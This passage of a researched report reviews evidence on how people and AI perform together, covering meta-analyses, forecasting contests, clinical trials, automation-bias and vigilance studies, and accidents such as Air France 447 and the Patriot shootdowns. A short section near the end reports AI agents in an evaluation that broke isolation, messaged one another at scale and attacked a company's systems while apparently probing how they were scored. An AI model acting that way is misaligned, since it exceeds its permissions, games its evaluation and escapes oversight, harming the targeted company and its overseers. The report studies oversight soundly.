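Most of that software classified images or predicted a category or number. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier review for generative AI, such as chatbots and other systems that produce text, images or code. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with generative AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

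The second figure comes from 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most researchers did not measure the AI alone. The other comparisons, about 91% of the total, cannot show whether a chatbot would do better on its own. The experiments that did measure the AI alone may differ from the rest, for instance by using tasks that a chatbot can finish unaided.

The confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, so the change does not show that pairs are getting worse. It is more certain that the effect is negative than how large it is. Chatbots can discuss a case and answer questions, which the older software mostly could not, but the average pair still does not outperform its stronger member.

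Pairs did better, by both standards, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In a housing claim, software might extract the income figures from payslips while an official decides who counts as a member of the household. In case-splitting, by contrast, one party handles the whole claim, but both methods reduce the number of answers that people can spoil. The statistical support is modest, because the *p*-value for synergy was 0.031. Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about once in 32 tests, and Vaccaro's team ran many such tests without correcting for how many they ran. Experiments with divided work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

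AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. They began with 15,495 records and kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts, then 420 after reading the full papers. Vaccaro's team checked 30 papers at each stage, which it describes as a sanity check. An auditing agent built on another developer's model also checked 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data. Even if the auditor missed nothing, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all the papers.

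Errors on that scale probably would not reverse the main result, which matches what the same researchers found by hand in 2024. They could matter more for the findings about divided work, which depend on how an agent classified each experiment. The search also left out preprints and papers in languages other than English. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the 0.53 estimate may be too high.

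### Whether people had a chance to learn

A person can use advice well only after learning when it is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers in the first review to check whether participants had any opportunity to learn this (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026). Only 10 of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answer after deciding.

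Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the machine also explained its answers. Synergy then averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, and the latter was clearly below zero. Berger and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit models with and without an effect of feedback. The factor was only 2.36 across all the studies, but 21 among those with explanations. Without explanations, they found no sign that feedback helped.

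A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and participants who never see the right answer cannot discover this. Participants who see both the explanation and the right answer can learn, for example, that the software is reliable when it cites income but unreliable when it cites household size. This would also explain why Vaccaro's team found no overall benefit from explanations in 2024, since the average combined helpful explanations with harmful ones.

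The evidence is correlational, however, because none of the 74 papers compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback. If one team gives feedback in a bird-identification task and another gives none in a fake-review task, the first will probably report higher synergy even if the feedback taught its participants nothing, because people are better at recognising birds than fake reviews. Researchers can also give immediate feedback more easily when a task has a clear answer, and such tasks may suit pairs for other reasons. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, adding one other feature of the studies each time, and the direction of the result held. A single recorded feature is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but several acting together, or one that nobody recorded, still could.

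The positive figure also comes from only 24 comparisons, drawn from four papers according to the supplement's list of studies. Its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so a small loss remains possible. The evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with poor results is stronger than the evidence that adding feedback would produce synergy.

Berger and colleagues examined three of the data sets decision by decision. People moved towards a more accurate machine's answers over time only when they had informative signals to learn from. This learning would shrink the losses from pairing, but a person who copies the machine adds nothing to its accuracy. The pair can achieve synergy only if the person learns which of the machine's answers to reject.

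An agency would also struggle to provide feedback. It may learn months later that it paid someone who did not qualify, but it often never learns that it wrongly refused a family that did not appeal. Officials who see only the first kind of error could learn to refuse too often. Stefan Herzog, who led the reanalysis with Julian Berger, suggests in *Max-Planck-Institut*, an article on the German site wissen.de, that chatbots could make it easier to give people personalised feedback and explanations. It is still unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI.

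### A tournament and a competition

Two recent contests seem to support opposite conclusions. In the first, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, 2026) asked people and about twenty language models to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. People and models made their predictions in late 2025, before the fundraising closed, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, using anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Between them, 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each. Three investors with business-school training were filmed ranking all 30 projects on paper.

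The main measure was the rank correlation between predicted and actual funds, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. Csaszar and colleagues also calculated how much of the money raised by the five most successful projects went to the five each forecaster ranked highest.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Any two projects in the right order | Money captured by top five picks |
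|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Csaszar and colleagues averaged the best investor's ranking with the best model's, which gave a correlation of 0.67. This was much better than the investor's result and worse than the model's, the same pattern as in the meta-analyses. But no investor saw a model's forecast, so the result shows what happens when a fixed rule mixes a strong forecast with a weaker one. It doesn't show how an investor would have responded to the model's reasons, or whether the investor would have known when to ignore them.

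The managers ordered projects little better than chance overall, yet they picked the big successes about as well as the leading models did (last column). Csaszar and colleagues' explanation is that the managers mostly confused mediocre projects with one another. An investment firm that cares only about its top picks might have preferred the managers to any of the three investors.

The machine's lead over the best human is also uncertain. With 30 projects, the gap between 0.74 and 0.45 has a *p*-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold for significance. Both figures are the best of their group, chosen after the results were known. A firm choosing a model in advance might have picked one from the Claude family, which scored well on standard tests but ranked near the bottom of the models here. A second round, with 26 projects and no human forecasters, eased this concern somewhat, as Gemini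 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest.

The competition in *AgentDS Technical Report*, by Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), provides better evidence for pairs. Over ten days in October 2025, 29 teams with 80 members in total tackled 17 prediction problems from six industries, including insurance fraud and hospital readmission. They could use any AI tools. Luo and colleagues later gave the same problems to AI systems working without human guidance. On each problem, entrants scored between 0 and 1 according to their rank, or 0 if they submitted no answer.

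The best team's overall score was 0.860. The best system working alone, a data-analysis tool called MorphMind, scored 0.510 and would have come ninth. Claude Code, a programming agent, scored 0.458 and would have come tenth. The median team scored only 0.156, partly because teams got nothing for problems they skipped. Most pairs lost to the machines, so an organisation should expect to gain from its own data scientists only if they resemble the leading teams.

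Successful teams reported dividing the work, with people diagnosing what was wrong with a model and deciding what to try next, and AI writing the code. In the hospital problems, some participants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges that they knew but the data did not contain. Others chose a model with a slightly lower score on practice data because they suspected that the top-scoring one had merely fitted quirks of that data. Several teams started with autonomous agents but gave them up. These accounts fit the 2026 meta-analysis's finding about divided work, but they come from participants' own reports and code, and nobody assigned teams to a particular way of working.

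Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI working together do better than either alone, but their study had no group working without AI, so it cannot support that conclusion. The comparison with AI alone was also unequal, because the autonomous tools had 10 minutes for each problem, while teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem. The organisers had designed the synthetic data so that generic methods would do badly and specialist knowledge would help. The competition shows that skilled people can add a great deal when a problem rewards knowledge that the machine does not use, but not how common such problems are or how the tools would have done with ten days.

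The two contests' results are easier to reconcile given their different rules. The tournament gave everyone the same short summaries and barred the investors from looking anything up, so they could add little beyond a second opinion. The competition let people look for new information, test ideas and correct the machine's work repeatedly.

### Physicians and written cases

Trials of physicians with language models test experts, but on cases that are already written up. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The score covered their reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone,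 with a prompt written by the researchers, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

These physicians had access to a system that diagnosed better than they did, but they gained almost nothing from it. Some may have distrusted its answers, and others may have used it like a search engine, asking narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. These problems call for different remedies, since distrust is a matter of judgment and asking narrow questions is a matter of training.

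The results were better for decisions about treatment and further tests. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians five cases based on real patients and revealed the information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores were similar to those of GPT-4 alone.

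*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested a different way of pairing clinicians with AI. The clinician and a customised version of GPT-4 each assessed the case independently, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, average accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to show whether it was more accurate than the pairs.

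Redesigning the exchange therefore seems to have recovered much of the benefit that the physicians in the 2024 trial missed, although the cases and scoring differed. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three trials. All three used versions of GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. Better models would probably raise the machine's score, and the override condition would then be harder for physicians to meet.

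Written cases give the machine an advantage because whoever wrote them had already questioned the patient, noticed what mattered and put it into words. In a clinic, the physician does that work. A model that diagnoses well from a good summary may do badly from a confused conversation, and only trials with real patients can measure the difference.

### From the laboratory to an agency

According to the coding by Berger and colleagues, all 370 comparisons in the 2024 review came from laboratory or online settings, and 332 involved a single session. The median number of decisions was 30. A housing official may use the same software for years. In that time the official could learn its weaknesses, which would make the pair better than an experimental one, but could also stop checking it, which would make the pair worse. A session of 30 decisions is too short to show which effect is larger.

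A session of 30 decisions is also too short to study rare errors. Software that is right 99% of the time makes an average of 0.3 errors in 30 decisions, so about 74% of participants would see none. Experimenters usually get around this by using software that errs often, such as the hotel-review system that was wrong 27% of the time. Participants then have plenty of errors to catch and good reason to stay alert, so the share they catch may be a poor guide to what an official would do after three weeks without seeing an error.

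Many participants also have little reason to care about the outcome. Of the 370 comparisons, 141 came from experiments that paid for good performance and 88 from experiments that did not. The papers gave no information for the rest. Even participants paid for performance could lose only a bonus, while an official's mistake can get someone evicted. Real stakes might make officials more careful, or more inclined to approve whatever the software recommends. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited from online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants, so results from them may understate what trained staff would gain over working alone.

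Experimenters can score answers only to questions whose correct answer they know, such as the species of a bird or the sum a project raised. Some housing decisions meet this condition, including whether income exceeds a limit. Others, such as whether a tenant had a good reason to leave a previous home, may have no answer that every competent official would accept. The finding that pairs lose accuracy in decision tasks applies to the first kind. For the second, an experiment can measure whether officials agree with one another or with the software, but not how accurate they are.

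Most experiments give the person and the machine the same prepared material, which removes most of the person's opportunities to notice an unusual fact that the machine has missed. An official who can telephone a landlord or visit a flat has evidence that the software lacks, and the theory of overlapping evidence predicts that pairs gain most in this situation. Laboratory results may therefore underrate officials who have the time and authority to make such enquiries, but they are a fairer guide to officials who see only the file and the software's recommendation. Even when officials can make enquiries, the old finding about interviews is a reason to check whether the extra information improves their decisions.

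## How people perform as monitors: experiments and accident investigations

Engineers met the problems of supervising a machine for years in factories and cockpits, well before agencies bought decision software.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is a five-page paper by Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants in which a computer controls normal running and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. She argued that automating the normal running makes the operator's remaining job harder:

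1. Designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and loses the easy ones.
2. What remains is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires more skill than usual, because something is already wrong with the plant. But skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, while the same person after a long spell of monitoring may make it swing back and forth around the target.
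4. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in seconds cannot do this.
5. Watching fails too, because people cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks.

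Bainbridge thought monitoring had an even more serious problem. An organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, so Bainbridge called the checking "an impossible task".

Bainbridge's objection is too strong for some jobs. A housing official who could never calculate 1,000 awards in an hour can still notice that one is going to a family that has moved away. The objection is strongest when the person and the computer rely on the same instruments.

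In 1983 many monitors were former manual operators, and Bainbridge reported concern that later generations would not have their skills. The most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. But she wrote that the response must be automatic if a failure develops within seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) reassessed her paper.

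### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge took the half-hour limit from Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied radar operators for the Royal Air Force. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and press a key when it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, and did only slightly worse over the next hour. They still caught most of the jumps, so the experiment does not show that monitoring is impossible. But the volunteers saw a double jump every few minutes, whereas an official might wait weeks for a serious software error.

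People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in artificial luggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Better software makes errors rarer, so it could reduce the share of them that a reviewer catches while also raising the standard the reviewer has to meet. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people who rarely see a target mainly become more willing to answer "nothing there". They also raise fewer false alarms as a result, so review may lose less accuracy than the missed targets alone suggest.

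Results for drivers are less uniform. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload in partly automated cars as mixed. A driver on a busy motorway has more to look at than Mackworth's volunteers did.

### Following a wrong prompt

Even attentive people may follow a machine's output when other information shows it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. The standard experiment appears in Skitka, *Automation*, a report to NASA, and in a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint and watched gauges for readings in the red.

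Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it gave a correct prompt on 88, no prompt on six and a wrong prompt on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
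| Wrong prompts followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Overall score out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid made students miss events that almost everybody noticed without it, yet it improved their overall score. Skitka's figures imply that the aid alone would have scored 88 if it could have pressed the buttons itself. The pair scored only 0.67 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students made up for 47% of the aid's errors but failed to act properly on 5.6% of its correct prompts. At those rates, they would have lowered the accuracy of any aid that was right more than about 89% of the time. These figures slightly overstate the pair's performance, because Skitka counted any response to an event the aid didn't flag, right or wrong, as noticing it.

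The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it. It flagged 94% of events and they believed it flagged only 81%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain the result. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists several explanations that the researchers considered, including that people prefer the least mental effort and that they tend to work less hard when sharing a task, even with a computer. If these are right, telling people that a system is fallible will not be enough.

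Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they could have used five other indicators to check whether there was a fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Adding a second person may not improve monitoring. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong automated prompts. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong prompts, but they missed as many events. An agency that adds a second reviewer to every refusal should therefore check whether the two reviewers catch different errors.

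*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) summarises earlier research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect computer advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. These systems were old and fairly weak. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that, as AI has improved, overriding good advice has become the greater danger. It suggests that people want to contribute something to decisions they are responsible for. A recent experiment with heart sounds found both problems in the same participants.

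### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy without telling them. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and the picture of the sound also came from different recordings, another sign that something was wrong.

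Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. Designers call this second approach cognitive forcing, and expect it to make people think for themselves.

While the AI was 90% accurate, participants using it were right 81% of the time, so they did worse than the AI would have done alone. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. Half of the recordings in each block were abnormal, so tossing a coin would have scored about 50%.

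Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, the final answers of participants who had answered before seeing the AI's answer were 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so they must have been changing correct answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the machine. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

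The pair was not the best option in any of the four blocks. In the first, the machine alone would have done better, and in the other three, the physicians were more accurate before they saw its advice. But a hospital does not know in advance which block it is in. If it had removed the physicians because of the first ten recordings, every diagnosis in the last ten would have been wrong, whereas the physicians prevented some of those errors even though they monitored the machine poorly.

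The experiment exaggerates some difficulties and leaves out others. A classifier that is wrong every time is unlikely in practice, and the blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or boredom might explain part of the decline. Participants had no patient to examine and no vital signs to consult. They were not told the correct diagnosis after each recording, and the reanalysis by Berger's team suggests that people may need such feedback to learn when a machine is reliable. In a clinic, however, a malfunction might begin after months of good performance, when a physician has more reason to trust the machine and less time to question it.

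### Taking back control

A Level 3 car drives itself until it issues a takeover request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants, that measured the time from a request or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds.

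Experiments that changed one condition at a time show what matters:

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---:|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 seconds |
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound added to or used instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 seconds |

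The findings on closed eyes and on sound each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do so, probably because they first checked the mirrors or adjusted their position. A long takeover can therefore be more careful than a short one, which may consist of violent braking. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe warning time.

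Crashes depend on the slowest drivers. If drivers respond in time to 99.9% of a million requests, they still miss 1,000. The averages leave out anyone who never responded, which probably makes drivers look faster than they were. Many of the 129 studies also tested the same driver repeatedly, whereas a real emergency may be the driver's first in years. On the other hand, only five studies used a real car, and some drivers may respond more slowly in a simulator because nobody is in danger.

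Experiments on other kinds of work suggest that taking over from a machine gets harder the more the machine does. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on systems ranging from ones that gather and analyse information to ones that choose and carry out an action. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But people knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the machine failed, particularly once it moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In a housing agency, the risky step would be moving from software that totals a family's income to software that recommends a refusal.

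Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Suppose it prevents 2 errors per 100 routine cases but adds 30 errors per 100 cases in which the machine fails. It reduces errors overall if the machine fails in fewer than one case in 16. If errors during failures are much more harmful than routine errors, as they often are in aviation, failures must be much rarer than that for the automation to be worthwhile.

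Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these laboratory experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable. When they later studied licensed operators in nuclear control-room simulators, they did not find the expected trade-off. Professional operators have procedures, colleagues and years of training that student volunteers lack. The pattern that Onnasch's team found is therefore a reason to test how staff cope with failures, but a poor basis for predicting how many errors they will make.

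### Losing practice

Bainbridge's claim about fading skill is hard to test, because a proper test has to follow professionals at work. The best-known recent attempt is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

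Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without help.

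Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested to the Science Media Centre that the doctors might instead have been more tired. The number of colonoscopies in the study had risen from 795 before the AI's introduction to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. The results with AI partly support this objection, because doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before its introduction. Either the AI was of little use to doctors whose skills had faded, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the patients.

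Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched less actively when it was absent. That habit might fade faster than a lost skill would return. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so it cannot establish why they performed worse, but it gives hospitals that plan to keep doctors as a backup a reason to measure how well they perform without the AI.

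### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. On 23 March 2003, a battery's software misclassified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radar.

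The crew saw a missile symbol approaching, received no friendly identification signal, and fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), they had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they lacked communication links that could have given them a wider picture. The British investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

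On 2 April a Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after a false missile track appeared. In *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre reports that a commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Removing the crew would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had already classified it as a threat and would probably have fired sooner. Removing the software might have saved it, but people cannot track and intercept a ballistic missile without computers. In the second case, a separate human approval might have prevented the launch, but the crew in the first case also had to approve their launch. Both cases are reasons to improve the identification of friendly aircraft and, where the threat allows, to give crews more time to decide.

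### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered ice crystals, which blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control system turned off the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

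According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency (2012), the pilots could see their altitude and the angle of the nose, and for 54 seconds they could hear a continuous stall warning. But the speed readings disagreed, and no instrument showed the angle at which the air was meeting the wings. At very low speeds the computers rejected the measurements and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither co-pilot had trained to handle unreliable airspeed or fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

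Of the four cases, this one is closest to Bainbridge's argument, because the automation left the hardest part of the flight to people who had never practised it. An aircraft without pilots would also have had no working autopilot. But the speed readings recovered within about a minute, so a system that held the nose angle and engine power steady would probably have avoided the stall. Pilots who routinely flew by hand at altitude might also have recovered. Removing the pilots or the autopilot would not by itself have made the flight safe, but dividing the work differently might have.

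### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself under the supervision of a test operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the earlier record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

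The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the operator got only 0.2 seconds' warning. The operator could have seen Herzberg without a warning, but had been looking down at a phone for most of the last six seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

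The machine alone would also have killed Herzberg, because the operator did nothing that changed the outcome. An attentive person driving an ordinary car would probably have avoided her. The simpler emergency braking system that Volvo, the manufacturer, had built into the car might have avoided her too, but Uber had switched it off. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. In this case the pair was worse than either an attentive driver or the simpler system, but the car was a prototype, and its failure is not evidence of how often today's driverless cars crash.

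### Petrov and the false missile warning, 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that used satellites to watch for an American nuclear attack. The computer reported one missile launch and then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Soviet investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

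Most of what the public knows about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own interviews, including those that David Hoffman used in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Petrov knew that the satellite system was new, and he doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, the first two considerations were relevant, but the computer did not take them into account. Petrov was still unsure, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

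If the satellites had been linked automatically to the missile forces, with no person in between, the false alarm could have started a nuclear war. Removing the satellites would have prevented the false alarm but also reduced the warning of a real attack. It is unclear how close the incident came to war, since Petrov could not launch anything himself and the officers above him might also have rejected the warning.

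His success also depended on who was on duty. Petrov believed that his colleagues, whose education was purely military, would have passed the alarm on. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their own safety measures would work without it. Petrov's decision supports that view. But the same variation means another officer might have passed the alarm on, and a government cannot rely on having the right person on shift.

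### Agents without step-by-step approval

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber-security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person was approving each step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source. A person with the authority to refuse individual actions might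 have stopped the attack early. But reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take one person nearly 1,170 hours, so approval would have become a formality unless OpenAI had run far fewer agents or slowed them down.

### Errors that nobody records

Accident investigators can reconstruct a failure in a real emergency second by second, which no experiment does. They found, for example, that a stall warning stopped when the stall got worse, which few experimenters would have thought to test. But they start from cases in which somebody died, so their reports cannot show how often monitoring fails. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 dangerous errors and people stop 990 of them. Investigators will write ten reports about monitors who failed, the same number they would write if the machine made only ten such errors and people stopped none.

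An accident can look different once you know how often similar situations arose without one. In its 2005 report on Patriot, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights during the main fighting in Iraq and some 60 Patriot units. Batteries had so many chances to misidentify friendly aircraft that even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths. The BEA likewise examined earlier flights on which Airbus crews lost reliable airspeed readings at cruising height and landed safely, so judging pilots by Flight 447 alone would underestimate what they can do.

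Averted accidents seldom leave such a record. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A physician who ignores a wrong heart-sound classification may leave no record. Wrong overrides are also easy to miss, because some families who are refused never appeal.

Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's errors, because the researchers know every error it makes. But rates from short sessions with frequent errors may not hold in a control room or a benefits office. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, already consider the evidence strong enough to advise hospitals not to depend on vigilance alone. A hospital that wants to know how its own staff perform has to record what the machine recommended, what the physician did and what happened to the patient, including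 when nothing went wrong.

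## Field trials in clinics and courts

A field trial tests an arrangement on real cases. Trained staff make the decisions, and their mistakes can leave a cancer untreated or put someone in jail. The work goes on for months, and the errors staff are looking for are as rare as in ordinary practice. If the trial assigns the software to cases at random, those with and without it should otherwise be alike on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the software.

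Few field trials let the machine decide alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical method designed for settings where a person must make the final decision "for legal or other reasons". In a talk on the paper, Imai (2025), one of the researchers, suggests that people may want to hold someone accountable even if that person's decisions are not the best available. A hospital would also want good evidence before letting software send patients home without a clinician seeing them, but it has little such evidence without a trial. Most trials therefore compare a person working alone with a human-machine pair, which can show augmentation but not synergy.

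### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest such trial in breast screening is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 eligible women to this double reading or to reading supported by software, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software gave each scan a risk score and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

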